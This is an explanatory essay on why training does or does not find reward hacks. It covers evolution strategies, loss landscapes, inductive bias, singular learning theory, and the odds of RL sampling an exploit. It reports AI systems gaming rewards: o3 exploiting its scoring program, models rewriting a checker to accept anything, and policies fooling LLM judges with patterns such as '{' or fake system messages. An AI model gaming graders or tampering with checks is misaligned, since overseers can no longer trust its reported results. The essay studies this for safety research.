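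In one run of Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, the agent found a bug. It finished the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happened.

| Average Q*bert score over 30 test games | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
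|---|---|---|---|
| Basic evolution strategy | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's version | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

Even the best network often missed the bug, scoring low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. At an earlier checkpoint, none of the six runs averaged more than 8,275.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues claim that evolution strategies behave very differently from traditional reinforcement learning, exploiting the environment in some games and getting stuck in others. They base this on watching the agents play. Their results table includes no reinforcement learning runs, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have missed the bug. The comparison with OpenAI's version is also weak, because the difference between one success in three runs and none in three could easily be luck.

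The same methods also missed good ordinary play. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent in most runs learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. This scored far better than random play, and the paper suggests that such an easy solution was hard for the search to leave. A valley can keep a search from reaching either an exploit or the intended solution.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares evolution strategies directly with reinforcement learning. Each method trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer briefly, with a reward that depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. With no KL penalty or a very weak one, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution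 strategy had no penalty and didn't hack the reward in any reported run, although its average reward was about as high.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO varies its choices token by token and can reinforce a single lucky symbol, whereas an evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of networks. Under an evolution strategy, an exploit whose neighbours score badly gets little support, like the lone 10 among zeros. They say this explanation still needs direct evidence, and the experiment covers one task with four runs per setting.

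Some of their other claims for evolution strategies have held up less well. They reported much higher accuracy than GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle, but *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found GRPO slightly ahead on nearly every maths and reasoning task it tried. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), other work has found that evolution strategies change the weights more than GRPO does and cause more forgetting in small models. Yet in the experiment on short answers, the evolution strategy's two reported settings had KL divergences of 0.27 and 0.81, and every GRPO setting had a higher divergence. The models and tasks differ, but a method that changes the weights more evidently doesn't have to change behaviour more on the prompts that matter.

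Evolution and reinforcement learning both find exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising solutions from across machine learning, many of them exploits found by reinforcement learning. Such a collection can't show how often a search misses an exploit, because people only report the exploits that were found.

### Are there any real barriers in high dimensions?

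The valley in the example blocks the search because there is only one way across. A network with a million weights gives the search a million directions to move in, and a valley that blocks one of them may be easy to go around. If so, the pressure metaphor is more accurate than the example suggests.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues made an influential version of this argument in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). A downhill search on an error surface gets stuck at a point only if the surface curves upwards in every direction. As a rough illustration, if each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance that all curve up would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Flat points are therefore much more likely to be saddles, which curve up in some directions and down in others, like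 a mountain pass, than points where the search gets stuck.

Dauphin and colleagues drew on a theory of random error functions, which predicts that points with high error have many downward directions and that nearly all true dead ends have an error close to the lowest possible. They found the same pattern in a small network with one hidden layer trained on shrunken images. They also warned that the ground around saddles tends to be nearly level, which slows training so much that it appears to have stopped at a dead end.

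For reward hacking, the argument matters most when the exploit scores far better than the intended solution. If the proxy objective also resembles a random function, which is a large assumption, then some small change to the intended solution probably improves the score, though it needn't lead towards the exploit. If the two score about the same, the intended solution can still be a local optimum under the theory, where no small change improves the score.

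Two papers from 2018 added evidence from larger networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. The error rose steeply along the straight line between two such networks, in one case to 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. They then looked for a path with a single bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path, measuring the loss there, and moving the bend to reduce it. The resulting paths had nearly constant loss from end to end.

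Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths with a method from chemistry that lays a chain of points between two networks and pulls the chain down into low-loss regions. The networks at the ends were different, since in the main architectures no two shared more than 70 per cent of their mistakes. Networks along a path can also differ from those at its ends. In one test by Garipov and colleagues, combining the network at one end with one 40 per cent of the way along improved accuracy as much as combining the two end networks.

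Later work mostly agrees. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) estimates that large networks generally have lower barriers than small ones. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) proposes that a low-loss path may exist between any two networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. *Model Merging* (2026) is more cautious and notes that there is no general theorem for deep networks.

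### Why training may not take the path

These results address whether a path exists, and the methods that construct one need both endpoints in advance. Draxler and colleagues estimate that computing one path takes about as much computation as training the network once. During training, the optimiser has only its current position, not the location of an exploit. If the loss is constant along the path, the gradient has no component along it, so gradient descent without noise doesn't move along it. The endpoints in these experiments were also all ordinary image classifiers, so none of the paths connects an honest solution to an exploit.

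Each training step uses a small batch of data, which adds noise that might carry a network along a level path. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that this noise tends to hold the network back instead. The effect is like that of random knocks on a ball in a gully with a level floor that narrows in the middle. The knocks keep pushing the ball up the sides, and it tends to drift away from the narrow middle towards the wider parts.

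In their simplest model, y is the position along the floor, x is the distance from its centre line, and the error is ½g(y)x². A larger g means a narrower gully. At temperature T the noise spreads x with a variance of T/g(y), so the long-run probability of being at y is proportional to

1/√g(y)

If g is four times as large in the middle as at the ends, the ball is half as likely to be at a given point there. With 100 sideways directions that all narrow this way, it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as likely. (The paper's formula omits a factor of one half, which exaggerates the effect but doesn't change the argument.) T cancels out, so extra noise, which helps a search cross an ordinary valley, doesn't make the ball any more likely to be in the narrow part.

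Di Carlo and colleagues then measured this in image classifiers. Along low-loss paths between trained networks, the loss surface curved more sharply in the middle than at the ends, although the loss was no higher there. They placed networks partway along a path and trained them, moving them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted towards the ends, even over a stretch where this raised the loss. Smaller batches and larger steps, which both add noise, made them drift faster. The researchers call crossing such a path "effectively forbidden", meaning extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

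This is good evidence that training needn't follow a given low-loss path, but it doesn't rule out training taking another route. Many low-loss paths connect any two networks, and the methods for finding them may favour a certain kind. Networks that were free to leave the path moved off in other directions.

For large language models, a better argument against barriers is that useful changes may lie all around the starting weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models, kept the copies that did best on a task, and combined their answers by voting. In large models, a substantial fraction of the random changes helped and the method was competitive with PPO and GRPO, whereas almost none of the changes helped in small models. If exploits were as common around a model as these improvements, random changes would find them without crossing a barrier.

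Other experiments make this less likely. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models perform almost identically within a region of weights and quickly lose all their abilities outside it, so a larger random change may just break the model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search on 18 models with a set of school maths problems. It kept the 20 best of 300 random changes and tested them on new problems. On average only a fifth still helped, and in six models none did. The paper argues that random changes find a behaviour only if the region of weights that produces it is wide.

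In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added a random bias to a model's scores for possible next tokens instead of changing its weights. On most reasoning tasks, this did at least as well as changing all the weights. They conclude that the gains can come from producing varied answers, selecting the best variants and voting. If so, the random changes mostly draw on answers the model was already fairly likely to give, and are a poor way to find an exploit it almost never produces.

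## Why does training settle on one high-scoring solution and not another?

Even with no barriers in the way, training reaches some solutions more often than others that score the same. For example, the line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, but the three points give no reason to prefer either. A learning system that reliably learns the line has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the objective equally well.

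The nitrogen leaks equally fast through a drilled hole and a rusted hole of the same area. If training worked this way, it would be about equally likely to produce either of two solutions with the same score. Experiments on image classifiers show that one can be far more likely than the other.

### Networks that could memorise but mostly don't

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A network with 1.6 million parameters still memorised every label, but it scored 9.78 per cent on new images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also got every training image right, but it scored 85.75 per cent on new images, without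 any of the usual measures against memorising.

Learning the random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones. Networks also learned the labels when random pixels replaced the images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned about 95 per cent of a million random labels.

A network that had only memorised the true labels would have a perfect training score without being able to recognise anything, so it would be an exploit in the sense used here. The network has room for this solution, and gradient descent can evidently find solutions of this kind when memorising is the only way to fit the labels, but it usually doesn't when the labels make sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the explanation can't be that the networks can represent only simple rules, because they can represent almost anything.

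The bias also varies with the kind of network. Zhang and colleagues trained a plainer network, without the layers that scan an image for local patterns, on the same true labels. It had about as many parameters and also got every training image right, but it scored only 52 per cent on new ones.

### A bad solution with a perfect score

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, steered training into a solution of this kind. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual small-batch method.) They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels at random in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had learned these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels.

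The table gives the accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images for one network, ResNet18, averaged over five runs. In every case the network got practically all the training images right.

| Training on the correct labels | From a random start | From the bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| SGD with a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SGD with momentum (each step keeps some of the last step's direction) | 89.2% | 89.0% |
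| SGD with shifted and mirrored images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| SGD with all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

This is the clearest known case of a solution that exists but that training doesn't normally reach. The network that scores 56 per cent on new images has a perfect training score, and plain SGD stays near it when started close by. From an ordinary random start, the same algorithm finds a network that does much better on new images. Where training ends up also depends on the method. Adding any one of three routine techniques lets SGD largely escape the poor solution, and adding any two nearly closes the gap with a random start.

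Distance doesn't explain why ordinary training misses the bad solution. Relative to the size of the final weights, plain SGD moved 0.95 from a random start to the good solution, while the bad solution was only 0.88 from the random start. From the bad start, SGD needed to move just 0.21 to fit the correct labels, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it changed the existing network only as much as was needed to fit them.

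Training on random labels first isn't always harmful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on fresh images, and found that the first stage sometimes helped. The damage in the table comes from a start designed to cause it, using the same images that the network then had to learn with correct labels.

An ordinary training run also passes close to bad solutions without settling on them. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, and saved its weights at regular intervals. From each saved point they continued training with an altered objective that also rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of points. Each time they found a nearby solution that fitted the training data but did little better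 than chance on new data. On photographs of house numbers, a network trained with the altered objective classified all the training images correctly but only 28.2 per cent of new ones. Ordinary training from the same initial weights reached 97.1 per cent on new images.

### Does the bias come from the network or from gradient descent?

One explanation is that good solutions take up more room. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. According to the *volume hypothesis*, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025) discuss in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, the relative volumes of regions in this space mainly determine, apart from the loss, which networks gradient descent produces.

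Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each of their solutions. For the house-number networks, the regions around good solutions were larger than those around bad ones by a factor of at least 10 to the power 10,000. The factor is so large because small differences in width multiply across dimensions. If one region is 10 per cent wider than another in each of 270,000 directions, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.1 to the power 270,000, or about 10 to the power 11,000.

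If training landed in regions in proportion to their volume, it would resemble gas escaping through holes in proportion to their area. But the holes in a real container never differ in area by anything like this factor. An exploit with so small a share of the space would exist, but it would be practically impossible for this kind of search to find. However, the total share is what matters, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small regions with similar behaviour can add up. The same would be true of many different exploits.

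These estimates need some caution, because multiplying the weights in one layer and dividing those in the next by the same factor can change a region's volume without changing what the network does. Huang and colleagues say they don't know the right definition of volume. Their bad networks also came from an objective that rewarded wrong answers, and exploits that arise in practice may occupy much more volume.

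A more direct test is to find networks without using gradients. In guess-and-check, the computer redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. They could only test this with very few training examples, because the number of guesses needed grows so quickly with each example added. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, made a similar comparison and found that SGD did better, especially for wide networks. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and scaled the loss.

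In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) were able to use more data by borrowing a method from physics. It estimates how many settings of a network's weights have a given accuracy without drawing them one by one. They studied small networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. For handwritten digits, the table compares the accuracy on new images of the typical network that fits the training images with that of a network trained by gradient descent.

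| Training images | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design accounts for more of the result as data accumulate. Most of their comparisons fit this, but for a slightly deeper network the gap rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Whether the gap would close with tens of thousands of images and ordinary weights is still unknown.

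Mathematical proofs haven't settled this question. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. Guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the data as the network gets wider, but approaches perfect accuracy as it gets deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments, so the optimiser clearly contributes something in the wide case.

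Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a result more favourable to the volume hypothesis in *Deep lifts*. They pick the weights of a network W units wide and D layers deep uniformly at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, w wide and d deep, could explain the data, the chance of a wrong prediction on new data is at most about wdWD/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 wide and 10 deep, and a rule that fits into a network 10 wide and 3 deep, wdWD is 300,000, so the randomly chosen network starts to generalise with far fewer examples than its roughly 10 million weights. This happens because the large network's spare weights can vary a good deal without changing the output much, so the small network fits inside it in an enormous number of ways.

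The network's design and the optimiser probably both affect which solution training reaches, in proportions that depend on the network and the amount of data. If the outcome depends mostly on the volume each solution occupies in parameter space, an exploit that one training method misses will probably be missed by others too. If it depends heavily on the optimiser, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a change as small as adding momentum can determine whether training ends at a given solution.

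### What if the exploit scores better?

The bad classifiers only tied with the good ones on the training data, whereas a reward hack often scores higher than honest work. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. The theory quantifies how much simplicity can make up for a lower score. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI alignment.

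Suppose a learner begins with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule on n data points. The probability that ends up in the region around a given solution is roughly proportional to exp(−F), where F is the *free energy*:

F = nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss per data point, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Training settles on the solution with the lower F.

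The first term, nL, comes from each data point multiplying the probability of a setting of the weights by exp(−loss), which gives exp(−nL) after n points. The second term comes from the volume of nearby settings that remain about as probable as the solution. After n points, these are the settings with a loss within about 1/n of the solution's. Their volume shrinks roughly as n to the power −λ, so its negative logarithm is roughly λ log n. At the bottom of an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2. If the weights can move in some directions without raising the loss, λ is smaller and more of the volume remains.

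Suppose an exploit has a loss of 0 and λ = 50, while the intended solution has a loss of 0.001 and λ = 20. The exploit scores better but is more complex.

| Data points | F of the exploit | F of the intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 576 | 330 |
| 390,000 | 644 | 647 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,276 |

The exploit is more likely than the intended solution only when 0.001n is greater than 30 log n, which requires more than roughly 390,000 data points. At 100,000 points the odds against it are more than 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, even though it scores better. Once the two are equally likely, the odds shift quickly, and another 5,000 data points make the exploit about 100 times as likely as the intended solution.

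If the intended solution also had a loss of 0, training would never come to favour the exploit, however much data was added. By this rule, a flaw in the objective is therefore much less dangerous when the intended solution can get the best possible score and is also simpler than the exploit.

The formula leaves out smaller terms and holds only for large n. According to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), when a switch happens at a small n, slight changes in λ or in the missing constants can invalidate the prediction.

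A bigger problem is that gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that the Bayesian learner would consider most probable. Applying the formula to SGD also requires assuming that a longer training run acts like a larger n. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a clear exception, because under plain SGD the network that started badly kept a complicated solution although a simpler one fitted the data just as well. The Bayesian rule has no equivalent of a bad start, because it weighs every region of the space at once. Still, SGD may follow the rule loosely when it starts from random weights, and Di Carlo and colleagues' finding that noisy training drifts towards wider regions is consistent with this.

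### When the simple solution is the wrong one

Inductive bias has so far worked in the designer's favour, but the simplest solution is sometimes the exploit. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many examples of shortcuts, which they define as rules that do well on the usual tests but fail under different conditions. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on and miss a cow on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays may rely on a mark that shows which hospital took the scan.

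Swapping the numbers in the free-energy example describes this situation. The shortcut now has a loss of 0.001 and λ = 20, and the intended rule has a loss of 0 and λ = 50. The shortcut then has the lower free energy up to roughly 390,000 data points. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this case, in which learning selects a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one even though the objective correctly favours the aligned one. Enough additional data corrects this. But if the shortcut never fails on the training data, its loss is also 0, and more data of the same kind only increases its lead.

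Proofs of good generalisation don't rule out such shortcuts. Madhow and Wang measure error on new data from the same source as the training data, so if cows always stand on grass in that source, a model that detects grass instead of cows will still have low error.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The theory predicts that training will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The paper tests this with an agent that had to take the shortest route to a piece of cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

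The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. In the last stage, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. Heading for the corner is a shortcut that often earns the reward even though the agent isn't aiming for the cheese. Further training removed this shortcut because it left reward uncollected in the other episodes. In this case, the exploit came from too little optimisation, the opposite of what the pressure metaphor predicts.

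The experiment used one small grid, so its agreement with theory doesn't show that large language models learn in the same order. It does suggest that a shortcut lasts only as long as the training data doesn't penalise it. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the simple policy would have had no regret, and nothing in training would have led the agent to a different policy.

"Simple" also needn't mean simple to a person. Huang and colleagues trained networks to separate a ring of red dots from a ring of blue dots, which a circle between the two rings would do. The networks found the circle when the rings were far apart, but when the rings were close together, the networks drew boundaries around separate groups of red dots. A circle is still the easiest solution to describe in words, but in the second task it passes so close to the dots that small changes in the weights would spoil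 it. A designer therefore can't tell which solution training will favour just from which is shortest to describe in English.

### GPT-3 and the strategies it didn't pursue

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues that strong optimisation doesn't find every way to improve a score, and he uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example. Training heavily optimised GPT-3 to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A model could get a low loss by reading only very predictable text, such as the same word repeated for ever. But Pope argues that when GPT-3 is asked to choose its own training data, it doesn't choose the most predictable text or behave as though it wanted a low loss. He compares this with human vision. The visual cortex learns to predict what the eyes will see and can influence how a person moves, but people don't spend their lives in dark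 rooms, where prediction would be easiest.

The best reply is that GPT-3 never had this strategy available during training. Its developers had already chosen the text, and the model's output didn't affect which passage came next. A preference for easy text couldn't have lowered the loss, so the gradient didn't point towards one. The example shows that heavy training on a score needn't create a desire to improve that score by any means. It is only weak evidence about whether training would pass over a strategy that did improve the score. In METR's test, o3 had access to the program that was scoring it, and it exploited that access.

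The dark room is a better example, since a person can walk into one and make the world more predictable. But people also get hungry and bored, so prediction error is only one of the things that shape what they do.

The bad image classifiers support Pope's conclusion better than GPT-3 does. The solution that scored 56 per cent on new images had a perfect training score and was available during training, but SGD didn't reach it from a random start. However, its training score was no higher than the good solution's. When an exploit gets more reward than honest work, reinforcement learning can move the policy towards it, provided that the policy produces the exploit often enough for the grader to reward it.

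## Can reinforcement learning exploit what it never samples?

A policy-gradient step can reward an exploit only if the exploit appears among the sampled responses. The chance of this depends on the exploit's *propensity*, which is how often the policy produces it before training.

### What a group of samples can teach

GRPO weights each response by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, as in the basic policy-gradient step, but also divides by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage:

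Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

If all the responses in a group get the same reward, whether they all failed or all passed, every advantage is zero. A KL penalty, if there is one, still applies, but it only pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the advantage of a rewarded response depends on how many others in its group also got the reward. For a group of eight, the values are:

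| Responses rewarded | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each rewarded response | 2.47 | 1.62 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0 |

If the policy's only successful answer to a prompt is a cheat, that cheat gets seven times the weight it would get if six honest answers had also passed.

The effect on unsampled responses is easiest to see in a policy that is just a table, with a separate score z for each response. The policy turns scores into probabilities by taking exp(z) and dividing by the total. One training step then changes the score of response k in proportion to

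(total advantage of the samples that are k) − π(k) × (total advantage of all samples)

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the second term is zero. If k isn't among the samples, the first term is also zero, and k's score doesn't change. Its probability changes only because all the probabilities must still add up to 1.

Unlike the entries in a table, a language model's responses all depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one response also changes the probabilities of others. Sampling therefore limits which responses the reward can reinforce directly, but responses that were never sampled can still become more likely.

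### The odds of seeing a rare exploit

Suppose a run has 300 steps with 256 samples each, or 76,800 samples in all. If each sample is an exploit with probability p, the chance of sampling at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^76,800.

| Propensity | Expected appearances in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 1 in a million | 0.077 | 7.4% |
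| 1 in 10 million | 0.0077 | 0.8% |

At equilibrium with β = 0.05, a policy would use the one-in-a-million exploit 99.8 per cent of the time, yet about 93 per cent of runs of this length would never sample it. A run would need about 2,700 steps for an even chance of sampling it at least once, and about 11,700 for a 95 per cent chance. The nitrogen in the litre box undergoes far more trials than such a run in a trillionth of a second.

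One appearance of the exploit may not be enough either. Even if that appearance made the exploit ten times as likely, the policy would produce it less than once, on average, in another 76,800 samples.

The calculation assumes the propensity stays the same until the exploit appears. It also averages over all training prompts, so an exploit that is extremely rare overall could still be common on a few of them.

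### Which loophole does a policy find first?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether researchers can predict an exploit from the starting policy and the grader. Their graders were LLM judges, language models that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct answer. Some judges accept nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They took 14 such patterns from earlier research and measured how often each of seven judges wrongly accepted them on 471 problems. The most robust judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of the problems, while one of the weaker judges accepted "{" on 63 per cent.

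They then defined the *exposure* of a pattern as its propensity multiplied by the judge's error rate on it. Each step uses 256 samples, so the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training is 256 times the exposure. For example, if the policy produces a pattern 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the exposure is 1 per cent and the expected number is 2.56 per step.

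The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely produced these patterns on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses to the candidate problems showed any. At that rate, even a judge that always accepted all 14 patterns would reward fewer than 0.03 such responses per step, or about eight in a whole run. When Lyu and colleagues trained this policy against a judge with known weaknesses, only 5 of the 76,800 samples showed a pattern, and none of the patterns became common.

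They therefore raised the propensities artificially before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. Across three versions of the policy, every pattern had each dose once, so its dose was unrelated to how easily it fooled the judges. They measured the resulting propensities and recorded the exposures before training.

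The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs, including three controls without seeding. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two tests in a row. They took the earlier test as the onset.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the pattern exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest judge error rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the 12, it had neither. The unseeded controls showed no exploitation.

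Error rates do much better at a different task, separating patterns that the policy will eventually exploit from those it won't. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, Lyu and colleagues calculated the chance that each score ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one. It was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the error rate and 0.847 for propensity. Many error rates were zero, which makes many of the harmless patterns easy to rule out.

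Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, with onset coming roughly twice as late when exposure was half as large. Exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. On the curve Lyu and colleagues fitted, a pattern that initially earns one reward per step takes about 280 steps to reach onset, and one that earns two takes about 140. At the unseeded policy's natural rate of less than 0.03, the same curve gives at least 11,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the range they tested, but it suggests that the controls were safe partly because they were short.

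### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose each pair so that the prediction based on exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

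| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per step | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| A | Empty claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| C | Empty claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| C | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

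In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure appeared first. In pairs A and B, that pattern fooled the judge less often than the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure finds the weakest point in a wall. Each onset fell within the range of steps the researchers had predicted, but before the middle of it.

Exposure at the start doesn't determine which pattern wins in the end. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the other pattern had replaced the early winner by step 300. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward is high, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often gets a positive advantage on average. But training can reinforce that pattern only if the policy still samples it. In the run shown for pair A, the empty claim of proof fooled the judge far more often, but the policy had stopped producing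 it, and it never took over.

### Closing one loophole

A rule that blocks a single pattern should have little effect if the policy wasn't going to find that pattern first. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with one pattern blocked, again recording their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of the four runs, and the error rate in none.

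In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the original winner won again. In the other two they blocked the original winner. Another pattern replaced it each time, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. This fits the pressure metaphor, because closing one hole moved the leak, much as Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy would suggest. But seeding had already made the replacement patterns common.

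Exposure failed in one run because it does not account for competition from the policy's other answers. It pointed to the fake system message, which the judge accepted 30 per cent of the time. But the judge accepted 26 per cent of the starting policy's answers overall, so the exploit was barely better than average and gained almost nothing.

### Why hard prompts made the difference

Competition with other answers also explains the largest contrast in the experiment. Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In no pair did it exploit the judge only on the easy ones. On the easy problems, even patterns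 that should have earned up to 9.4 rewards per step did not become more common.

The judges were no stricter about exploits on the easy problems than on the hard ones. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67 per cent of all answers to the easy problems and 19 to 23 per cent of those to the hard ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem.

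The difference is larger still once rejected exploits are included. If a judge accepts an exploit with probability f and accepts the average answer with probability q, the exploit's average advantage is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

With f = 0.69, this quantity is about 1.18 when q is 0.21 but only 0.10 when q is 0.64. If q is larger than f, training makes the exploit less likely. A policy that can do the task honestly is therefore partly protected even from exploits it samples often. Multiplying the quantity by propensity predicted slightly better than exposure did, with a score of 0.993 rather than 0.974. The mix of sources differed between the easy and hard problems, but the gap in acceptance remained when the researchers looked at a single source.

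These results come from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. A larger model might find exploits outside the 14 patterns, which the monitoring would have missed. The seeding dose had an effect in the expected direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment provides strong evidence that sampling determines which known exploit the policy adopts, but much less evidence about how large models first come to produce an exploit.

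### Where do the first samples come from?

One source is the data a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle was in one file and the program that checked the answer was in another, and the model could edit both. The model got the reward whenever the check passed, so it could cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the checker to accept anything.

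Both cheats were available to all eight models tested, but only two models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on the 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2 per cent of these, roughly 190, were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted. During reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning, two of the larger models reached a peak of cheating in 80 to 90 per cent of their attempts.

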